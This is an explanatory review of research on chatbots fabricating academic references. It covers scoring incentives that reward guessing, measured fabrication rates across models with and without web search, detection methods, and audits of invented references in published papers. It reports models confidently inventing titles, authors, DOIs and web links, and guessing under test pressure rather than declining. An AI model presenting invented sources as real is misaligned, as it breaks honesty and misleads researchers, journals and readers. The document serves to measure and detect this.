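The argument about scores is sound, and it fits the experience of Emsley, who asked for literature on the thalamus and received five references when fewer, or none, would have been better. It is less clear how much the tests cause such behaviour, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare how many references they invented. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a model that often declines to answer, even though the usual scoring penalises declining.

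### Asking the model again

If a model has learned nothing about a paper, its answers to questions about that paper should vary. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used this idea to detect invented references without looking anything up. They compared the method to interviewing witnesses separately and checking whether their stories match.

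Researchers drew 200 topics from a standard classification of computer science and had each of six models list five existing works on every topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a work as real if a web search found its exact title, a method that matched the judgments of four human experts on at least 99 of 100 sample titles. The share of invented titles was 46.8% for GPT-4, 59.6% for the ChatGPT model of the time and 76.7% for the worst model.

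The researchers then questioned each model about the works on its own list. In the direct version, they asked ten times whether a work existed and counted the yes answers. In the indirect version, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who had written it, and had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. Answers that changed each time suggested an invented title.

The two methods worked about equally well for GPT-4. Given one real and one invented title at random, either method rated the real one higher nearly nine times out of ten, compared with five by chance. Asking about authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest open model. Combining the methods gave the best results for every model, but the methods were much less effective on the smallest one.

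The failures follow from how the models make up titles. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Its answers agreed because the false title was so similar to the real one. The opposite error can occur when a model has learned a real paper's title but not its authors, so its answers vary.

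Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the models' weights often hold enough information to tell real references from invented ones, and that developers could reduce the problem by changing how models generate answers. They add that looking a reference up in an index is more accurate for anyone who only wants to check it.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) sent the same requests for references to ten models, three times each. Of the references that appeared in at least two runs, 88.9% were real, compared with 95.6% of those given by at least three models. Repetition therefore makes a reference more credible but doesn't guarantee that it exists.

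### Which references should go wrong most often

The theory and Niimi's results lead to several predictions, all of which follow from how often the training data mention a work:

- **Recent papers** should do worse than old ones. A paper published shortly before the training data end has few mentions, and a later one has none.
- **Rarely cited papers** should do worse than famous ones, even at the same age.
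- **Niche topics** should do worse than popular ones, because they have fewer well-known papers to draw on.
- **Long lists** should do worse than short ones. A request for twenty references on a narrow subject may exhaust the works that the model has learned.

Within a single reference, the title should be the most reliable part and the page numbers among the least reliable. Models should also make more errors when citing recent papers, and experiments support this prediction. All ten models Naser tested made more errors when the prompt asked for "recent" work than when it asked for "seminal" work.

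### What the theory leaves open

A chatbot that can search the web no longer depends on what its weights hold, so it should matter much less that a paper is rarely mentioned, but errors remain. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers. With web search on, they asked for the full reference in BibTeX, a format that reference software can read. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. Sometimes the authors, title and journal were all wrong, as if the model had substituted another paper, and sometimes only one detail was wrong.

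Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones, which Rao and Callison-Burch interpret as heavy reliance on memory even with search available. But recent papers are also harder to find, and they attribute a drop between AI papers from 2025 and those from 2026 to search indexes that had not caught up. Comparing popular and recent papers cannot separate the two causes. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3% when a separate program fetched the official records and the models revised their references against them, so many of the errors came from how the models found and copied the details.

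The scoring argument explains part of this, since Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual tests still reward a guess when a search finds nothing useful. But neither that argument nor the minimum error rate explains why a model would miscopy a detail from a page it has retrieved. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that they see no clear statistical reason why a model must misstate a text it has been given, since it could check its answer against that text. Unsupported citations of retrieved papers therefore need another explanation. The theory also counts any wrong detail as an error, so it cannot predict whether a reference will be fabricated or merely have the wrong page number.

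Researchers disagree about whether such errors are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that they are inevitable only for base models, because a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" never invents anything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* agrees but adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. A model can still avoid false answers by not answering everything. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, likewise distinguishes whether a calibrated model must produce falsehoods from how many it must produce.

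Naser concludes that the prompt induces models to invent references, and disputes the idea that the tendency is intrinsic. The ten models also answered 3,030 prompts that did not ask for references, and none of the answers contained a formal citation. Writers can therefore expect few references that they did not request, though the software that searched these answers was deliberately strict and could have missed a study named in passing. The finding does not contradict the theory, which concerns how often a model is wrong once it has given an answer.

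## Experiments that ask chatbots for references

The theory predicts that models invent references most often when asked about recent papers or obscure subjects, and towards the end of long lists, but it does not give a rate for any particular chatbot. To measure one, researchers send chatbots a fixed set of requests, look up every reference they give and count the false ones. The rates they find range from zero to 95%. The studies test different models, but differences in their requests and counting rules also explain much of the range.

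### The first tests, 2023–2024

Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to Fake It*, asked ChatGPT 20 questions from medical articles and requested references for its answers. Of the 59 references it gave, 41 (69%) did not exist, though most of these combined the names of real researchers in the field with a fitting title and a credible journal. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, had ChatGPT write 30 short medical papers. Of their 115 references, 47% were fabricated, 46% cited real works with wrong details, and 7% were real and correct. Athaluri and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, asked ChatGPT for 50 research proposals and checked 178 references. Of these, 28 (16%) had no DOI and could not be found on Google.

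These teams tested much the same program within months of each other, so the gap between 16% and 69% probably comes more from differences between the tests than from ChatGPT. A Google search turns up books, websites and passing mentions that a search of medical databases would miss. The samples were also small. Even if all 59 references in the first test were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 80%.

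Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics from many fields, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantial errors. Overall, about a quarter of GPT-3.5's references were real and free of substantial errors, compared with a little over 60% of GPT-4's.

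In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and colleagues (2024) set three chatbots the harder task of finding the studies behind 11 published systematic reviews, which aim to find every study on a question. They called a reference hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%. Only about 13% of GPT-4's references were among the studies included in the published reviews, so even its real references would have been little help to someone who needed a complete search. Rao and Callison-Burch report that DOIs were less accurate than the other details, with only 16–20% correct.

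Aljamaan and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, tested six chatbots, including some that could search. They gave each one the same ten medical prompts and asked for ten references each time. They scored every reference on six bibliographic details and on its relevance to the prompt, with higher scores for more errors. ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing both scored 11, and Perplexity scored 7. Elicit and SciSpace, which are built to search scholarly papers, each scored 1. Bing did no better than ChatGPT even though it searched the web, so search access did not guarantee accurate references. Bard produced no references in this test, whereas nine in ten of those it gave Chelli and colleagues were invented.

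### Newer models that answer from memory

GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, still fabricated references, although the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had suggested that the problem might soon disappear. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research*, Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental disorders. It fabricated 35 of the 176 references (20%), about the same rate that Walters and Wilder had measured for GPT-4 on a similar task two years earlier.

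The researchers chose disorders that differ in how familiar they are. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others barely notice. The theory predicts this difference between popular and niche topics. The researchers requested one general review and one on a narrower question for each disorder. The narrower request made a clear difference only for binge eating disorder, where the fabrication rate rose from 17% to 46%. That comparison is rough because the narrower review had only 24 references.

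Another 64 of GPT-4o's references were to real works but had errors, most often a wrong or invalid DOI. Together, the fabricated and erroneous references make up 56% of the total. In the same month, the technology site Tech.co ran an article headlined "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time" (Mallett, 2025). Linardon and colleagues' figures support that headline only if faulty references to real works count as fabricated.

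Naser ran a much larger test in 2026. Ten models from six companies, all without search, answered requests on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. They produced 69,557 references, which a program looked up in the indexes Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The share the program could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

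Here too, the unconfirmed share varied by subject. It was 26.6% in artificial intelligence, where most papers are free to read online, 39.4% in biomedicine and 50.1% in structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-5-mini had half the rate of GPT-5-nano, and the larger of two Llama 4 models from Meta had a rate of 33.5%, against 49.4% for the smaller. Newer models were not always better. The rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between generations, while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% to 56.8%. Naser speculated that Anthropic may not have tested its model for citation accuracy.

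Requests for recent papers produced errors in 74.1% of references, and requests for seminal ones in 55.0%. Both figures are higher than the 41.7% for all references, so the overall figure cannot be an average of the two. The prompts in the appendix suggest a reason. Naser also gave the models lists of candidate papers and asked them to pick five, and a reference copied from a list is easy to get right. If the overall figure includes those answers, the headline rates understate how often the models make errors when they work from memory.

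The appendix also weakens Naser's claim that models invent references only when a user asks for them. The comparison prompts produced no formal citations, but they told the models not to cite any papers, and the models followed that instruction. The result therefore doesn't show what models do when a user asks for a paragraph of background without mentioning references, which is probably the more common request.

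In their GhostCite study, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 areas of computer science. They extracted 331,809 references and could not trace the titles of half of them. The share they could not trace ranged from 14.2% for a DeepSeek model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. It was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

No model was reliable in every field. DeepSeek's rate of untraceable references was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in a category for topics that fit nowhere else. The average rate across the models was lowest in language processing, at 28.8%, and highest in digital libraries, at 80.2%. The date that the models gave for a reference mattered most. They dated some references to 2000, and 27.6% of those were untraceable, compared with 98.8% of those dated to 2025. Part of that rise is because the training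 data ended before or during 2025.

These results support the predictions about recent papers and niche topics. There is less support for the prediction about long lists, since Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references. One possible explanation is that a whole area of computer science has thousands of papers, and a model has learned far more than 30 of them. A test of search tools in cardiology suggests that papers on a narrow medical topic can run out sooner.

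### Chatbots that search the web

In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, experts checked the references that several tools found on four cardiology topics. When the researchers looked at lists of up to ten references, no tool had invented any. When they asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, 17% of those it gave, all after the eleventh place. Nine of the ten were on an emerging topic that also had the longest list, at 22 articles, so the test cannot separate the effect of length from that of novelty.

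In other medical tests, many tools of the same generation also invented no references. *Trust, truth and transparency* asked nine AI models for surgical information and found no invented references from five of them, including Perplexity and ChatGPT-5 in its slower "thinking" mode. xAI's Grok 3 invented 34% of its references, but its successor, Grok 4, invented none. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined a tool that looks up medical literature before answering clinical questions. The study checked 4,979 citations from 150 prompts and could not confirm that any was fabricated. It did not check whether the cited papers support the answers, and unsupported citations are the fault that searching the literature is least likely to fix.

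The largest test of web search in medical writing had less reassuring results. Shin and colleagues posted it as a preprint at the end of August 2026, and Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises it. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 cardiology review articles with web search on, and the researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. They found faults in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. The reviews averaged about 30 references each, so if the three models wrote lists of similar length, a typical GPT-5.5 review had three or four faulty references and a typical Claude or Gemini review had about nine.

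According to Yesil Science, 77% of the errors were misattributed references with valid PMIDs, and only 0.6% were pure fabrications. The 77% has to be a share of the errors, because no model had faults in more than 30% of its references. The 0.6% could be a share of the errors, which would mean the three models fabricated roughly a dozen references in total, or a share of all 8,050 references, which would mean about 48. Either way, fewer than one reference in a hundred was a pure fabrication.

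The low figure for fabrication may partly reflect how Shin and colleagues classified errors, which would make it less reassuring. A checker who starts from the title would call a reference with an invented title and another paper's PMID fabricated, while one who starts from the PMID would call it misattributed. The five references that Alkaissi and McFarlane received in early 2023 were of this kind, and they would count as misattributed under the description in Yesil Science.

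The summary adds that popular topics were as prone to errors as niche ones, because the difference between them was not statistically significant (P = 0.052). That value is barely above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so there may still be a real difference, as the earlier tests without search would suggest.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that chatbots attach to their answers. They tried to open all 23,269 links in ten models' answers to 100 research questions. They counted a failed link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had never saved a copy of the page, since a saved copy would show that the page had once existed. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the links failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were hallucinated by this definition.

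Rao and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, but gaps in the archive raise them, because a real page that vanished before anyone archived it counts as invented. They also excluded pages that block automatic visitors, as many academic publishers' pages do, so links to journal articles might give a different result.

The two "deep research" agents, which carry out many searches and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. Google's agent accounted for nearly all of that difference, with a rate of 13.3% compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. Google's agent also produced the most links, about 113 per question. For four other OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, the archive had no record of any of the dead links. A program that copies links from a real search index should sometimes return a page that has since gone offline,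 so Rao and colleagues suspect that these models were making up addresses instead of copying them.

Three newer models still gave dead links on a second set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields, and all three did poorly in medicine. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. The failure rate in medicine was 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

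Chatbots can get a reference wrong even when told which paper to cite. Rao and Callison-Burch gave models with search the title and first author of real papers, and most of the errors were omissions. Of about 23,000 details, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from another paper. Medicine was again the hardest of four fields, with 77.7% of details correct, compared with 86.8% in materials science. Models that consulted more sources were not always more accurate. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources per reference and got 81.4% of the details right, while Gemini 3 Flash typically consulted 8 and got 88.9% right.

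Xu and colleagues are the exception to the general finding that search helps. They ran their models with and without online search and found no consistent change, and GPT-5's share of untraceable references rose from 42.5% to 59.0% with search on. They attributed the problem to a basic limit of the models' knowledge, but their set-up does not support so broad a conclusion. They used an outside service whose switch turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together, and they note that this may not match the companies' own search tools. The models could also ignore the switch, so they may not have searched much.

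### Why the rates differ so much

Two models appear in both of the large tests from memory, so their results show how much the test method alone can affect the fabrication rate. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of 28.9% in Naser's test and 14.2% in the one by Xu and colleagues. The larger Llama 4 model had a lower rate in Naser's test (33.5%) than in the other (45.8%).

One cause is the threshold for a match. Naser's program gave each reference up to 100 points, 60 for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted it as real if it scored at least 80. Suppose a paper's title has ten different words, five of them in the subtitle, and a model cites the paper without the subtitle. Half the words match, so the title earns 30 points. If the authors and year are correct, the total is 70, and the program counts the reference as hallucinated even though the paper is easy to find. With a threshold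 of 65 points, the reference would pass.

| Model | Not confirmed at 80 points | Not confirmed at 65 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models together | 41.7% | about 17% |

The lenient column is probably closer to the share of references that do not exist. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 of them. It also found 8 of 75 that the program had rejected outright. The checker was a small language model, so this is a weak test, but it supports the lenient figures. At the strict threshold, most of the "hallucinated" references were real papers with errors in their details.

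Xu and colleagues compared only titles, not authors, journals or years. A reference with a correct title and invented authors would pass their test, while a real reference that left out the subtitle would fail. They checked 400 rejected references by hand and agreed with the program on 392, so the count is accurate by their definition.

The wording of the request matters as much. Xu and colleagues told the models to return exactly the number of references requested, with no empty list and no apology, so a model that knew of too few papers could not say so. Naser asked for at least eight papers but told the models to cite only those they were confident existed. GPT-5-mini did best in Naser's test and returned 3,555 references, less than half as many as most of the other models. GPT-5, a larger model from the same family, invented half of its references in the test by Xu and colleagues, where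 it had to fill a quota. The two tests differ in other ways, but the results fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that much invention is guessing under pressure to answer. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

A chatbot can also have a low fabrication rate because its citations are vague. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers checked the sources that chatbots cited in answers about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. They classed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations as fabricated, but 34 mentioned a guideline too vaguely to look up. The reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations, so it was more useful for a reference list even though both tools had a fabrication rate of zero.

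Finally, the tests cover different models, even where the brand is the same. Naser deliberately left out the largest and most expensive models, so the results cover the middle and lower end of each company's range. They are relevant to anyone who uses a free version or a cheap writing tool, but are of little use for judging a company's best model. The tests also go out of date quickly, because newer models are often on sale by the time a preprint appears. The most recent models in these tests are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in Shin and colleagues' preprint.

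### Remedies that researchers have tested

The easiest way to catch fabricated references is to ask more than once. In Naser's test, about nine in ten of the references that a model repeated were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared in a single run. Titles that two models gave were also more often real (87.4%) than titles that only one model gave (16.5%). Xu and colleagues also found that invented references, unlike real ones, mostly don't recur.

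However, the filter also discards real papers that only one model names, and these tend to be less famous. Agreement between two models from the same company is also weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more of their titles than other pairs did. Filters make sense for software that has to sort thousands of references, but for a writer with three to check, looking them up in PubMed is quicker and more certain.

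Naser also trained a program to spot invented references from their appearance alone. Given a random real reference and a random invented one, it rated the real one as more credible about 88% of the time, and about 83% of the time when the references came from a model it had not seen in training. The main clue was the author list, because only 5% of the invented references used "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. A prompt that asks for complete author lists would remove much of that clue, so the method is at best a first screening.

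Chatbots did badly when asked whether references were real. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, with search switched on. The models judged 38% correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best scorer, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. An average so far below chance is strange, and it may mean that the valid references were unusually hard to find or that the search switch again did little. One set of 100 references is too little evidence to conclude that models cannot check citations, but the result is a good reason not to trust a chatbot's verdict on a reference list.

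Models did much better when they had a proper checking procedure. Shin and colleagues tested a method called chain-of-verification, in which a language model breaks the checking into separate steps instead of giving a single verdict. They compared it with expert judgements on 270 references, 62 of them faulty. Yesil Science reports that the method caught 60 of the 62, including every misattributed and every fabricated reference, and correctly passed 98.6% of the sound ones, with about three false alarms. With only 62 faulty references, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 99%.

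Nearly a quarter of the references in that test were faulty. If only one in a hundred were, then among 10,000 references the system would catch about 97 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly flag about 140 sound ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. That is acceptable if a person checks each warning, but unfair to authors if a journal uses the warnings to reject manuscripts automatically.

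Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that opens each web link and checks the archive, and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By another count in the same paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were likely invented, so saying that under 1% were bad is slightly generous. Between 10% and 20% of the links could not be classified because of paywalls and blocked visits. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

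A working link shows only that a page exists, and the details of the reference may still be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise their references against the official records. Models that searched and corrected in one step introduced errors into 4.8% of the details that had been correct, compared with 0.8% when they finished searching before they revised. The improvement came from no longer leaving the facts to the model, which is also a reason to use ordinary reference software.

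The tests of these remedies check only whether a cited work exists and whether its details are right, so they don't show whether any of the remedies reduces unsupported citations.

### From a prompt to a printed paper

A prompt test measures what a chatbot returns, but the share of published references that are false also depends on how many authors ask for references, how many they keep, and how many errors they catch. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20% of a chatbot's references are wrong. If one author in five takes a tenth of their references from it and catches half the errors, 0.2% of all published references will be false. If half of all authors take half their references from it and check nothing, the figure is 5%, which is 25 times higher.

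Researchers know little about most of these quantities. Authors do not record which references came from a chatbot, and the requests in the tests are cleaner than real ones. Someone drafting a paragraph on heart failure may paste in their own text, ask for "a couple of citations" and use whichever model their university pays for. It is unknown whether this produces more errors than asking for ten papers on a named topic. The tests also leave out reviewers, copy editors and journals' DOI checks, each of which may remove some errors before print.

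Researchers also can't assume that a chatbot produced a false reference they find in a journal, because people misquoted and miscopied references long before ChatGPT's release in 2022. To learn how many false references reach print, researchers have to search the papers, as *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did with 111 million references.

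## Invented references in published papers

In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary about immune tissue around the ageing brain, nine months after publishing it. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the commentary's two authors had cited works by their PubMed numbers, then used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to turn the numbers into formatted references, and did not check the result. Most of the dozen or more references in the printed article match nothing in public databases.

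PubMed or ordinary reference software could have fetched the record for each number, but a language model working from its weights has to guess it. The authors presumably started with real works, so the model invented the references while formatting them, a step few people would think to check. They also used AI to make the commentary's figure, which PNAS forbids unless the software is the subject of the research.

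A journal published by Springer Nature retracted *Forty Years of Fertility Transition in Hong Kong* in December 2025, two months after publication, because AI had invented some of its references. The corresponding author, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, asked for the retraction and gave up an associate deanship. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article whose only author was an American high-school student. The student had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified the references before submission. The journal also reported evidence of manipulated peer review but declined to give details, so the case is a poor test of how well ordinary reviewers catch invented references.

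Some faults are also much smaller. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who works on detecting fabricated papers, received an alert that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited Cabanac's work. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that the cited title resembled that of a 2021 preprint by Cabanac, but the reference gave *Nature* as the journal and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental authors said that ChatGPT had helped identify references, that the team had verified them all, and that this "corrupted citation" had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the paper.

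Springer Nature's head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill about authors who could document that a translation tool had caused their false references. An author may therefore end up with such references without ever asking a chatbot for literature. But these accounts come mostly from the authors, who have an interest in calling the fault an accident. Such cases also come to light only when somebody happens to recognise a false reference, as Cabanac did, so they don't show how common the problem is.

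### Counting references that match nothing

Yin and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth is PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical journal articles, from which they took a random 10% of papers from 2020 to 2025.

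Their program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It found a close enough match for 95.1%. The remaining 4.9% amounts to more than five million references, far too many to be inventions. When the researchers checked unmatched references by hand, they found that usually the source was not academic or the program had extracted the title badly.

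They dealt with these two problems in turn. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references and accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title. The second rule is lenient, because an invented reference that several authors have copied will pass.

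Some references that fail every step are still real. The share of unmatched references stayed roughly level from 2020 until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then began to rise. Yin and colleagues treat the earlier level as the normal error of their method and count only the excess. Suppose the program normally fails to match 50 of every 10,000 references and in a later month fails to match 77. The excess is 27, or 0.27%, but nobody can tell which 27 of the 77 are invented.

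| Collection | Papers checked | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, though that rate is based on the fewest references, about 40,000 that month. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the monthly total because it is so large. Its count evidently covers the whole archive, not just the sample.

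Yin and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in the whole of 2025. Their data stop in August, so the last third of the year is a projection. They call the estimate conservative, mainly because they checked only titles and tolerated misspellings. It could be too high, though, because a 2025 paper cites some works so new that the indexes may not yet include them, whereas the works cited in a 2021 paper have had years to appear. The Google Scholar search should have found most of these newer works.

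### Many papers with a few false references each

Yin and colleagues found little sign that most of the excess came from a small number of fraudulent or very careless authors filling whole reference lists with inventions. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. On arXiv the corresponding rises were 3.6 and 0.1 points. SSRN is a partial exception, with rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points, so papers with mostly unmatched lists have become a noticeable minority there.

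The researchers also compared people who wrote affected papers with others who published in the same field at the same time. Some references go unmatched for ordinary reasons, so the researchers gave each unmatched reference a probability of being invented. If half of a month's unmatched references were excess, for instance, each would get a probability of 50%.

They found that affected papers had last authors who had published less up to 2022 than those in the comparison group. The gap was 27% for papers in PubMed Central, about 62% for those on arXiv and bioRxiv, and 73% for those on SSRN. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that an invented title is odd, and a single author has no co-author who might notice it. The scholars named in the invented references, by contrast, tend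 to be prominent already.

By 2025, researchers with affected papers had largely caught up with the comparison group in output. Relative to that group, their output had grown 1.33-fold in PubMed Central and 3.13-fold on SSRN. Yin and colleagues connect this with evidence that language models raise researchers' output. Career stage is another explanation, since many people with few papers in 2022 were just starting out and would have published more by 2025 anyway.

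### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them, and Yin and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators do not audit reference lists, so they were presumably rejecting these manuscripts for other weaknesses. Yin and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in submissions still reached the site.

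Peer review removed few of the remaining invented references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure may be somewhat too high, because some unmatched references are real works that the databases lack, and a good editor would leave those in.

Joe Shockman runs Grounded AI, which sells publishers a tool for checking citations. He told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that journals catch most of them. This can be consistent with the 85.3%, because Yin and colleagues followed only preprints that a journal went on to publish. Journals may keep out many invented references by rejecting the manuscripts that contain them and still overlook most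 of those in the manuscripts they accept. Alison Johnston, an editor at the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Some rejected manuscripts presumably go on to another journal.

A journal's impact is only a limited guide to whether its references are real. In PubMed Central, the lowest-impact tenth of journals had markedly more invented references than the rest, and the top tenth had markedly fewer. Among the journals in between, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

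### The Lancet audit

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that started from the references' identifiers instead of their titles. According to HealthDay, they took 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 from the open-access part of PubMed Central. Those papers contain 125.6 million references, and the researchers kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier (PMID).

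CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the program checked each reference. It fetched the record for the reference's PMID and compared it with the printed details. Filters removed mismatches that were false alarms, such as a shortened title. The program then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers counted a work found under another identifier as a reference error and a work found nowhere as a fabricated reference. This procedure would catch references like the one Alkaissi and McFarlane printed in 2023, which gave a non-existent paper on bone the PMID of a urology paper.

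Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the share had climbed to one paper in 458, and among those published between 1 January and 18 February 2026 it was one in 277.

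Press reports also mention a twelvefold rise, which refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. 李 and 梅 treat the last figure as the share of papers affected, but that share was one in 277, or about 36 in 10,000. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026.

As in the larger audit, most of the affected papers had few false references. Of the 2,810 papers, 2,564 had one or two and 246 had three or more. The worst cases seem to be of a different kind. In a 2025 paper on ways of joining the ureters to the bowel, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers could check were fabricated, and all 18 fitted the narrow surgical topic and named real urologists. In another case, 11 papers published in a single surgical journal in one year had the same two core authors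 and contained 15 fabricated references in total, on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues saw this as consistent with a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts.

Review articles contained invented references 57% more often than other papers (16.7 against 10.6 in every 10,000). Much of this difference may arise because reviews usually have longer reference lists and the rates are per paper. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the cases were concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers, and that one of these, which Topaz would not name, had more than fourteen times the rate of the most selective journals. The audit covered only open-access papers, so it can't be used to compare them with subscription articles.

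In a test on 500 records, 91% of the references that the system flagged as fabricated really were. If that holds throughout, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are real works. Practical Neurology points out that the researchers did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but told Retraction Watch that considerable detail about the method was lacking.

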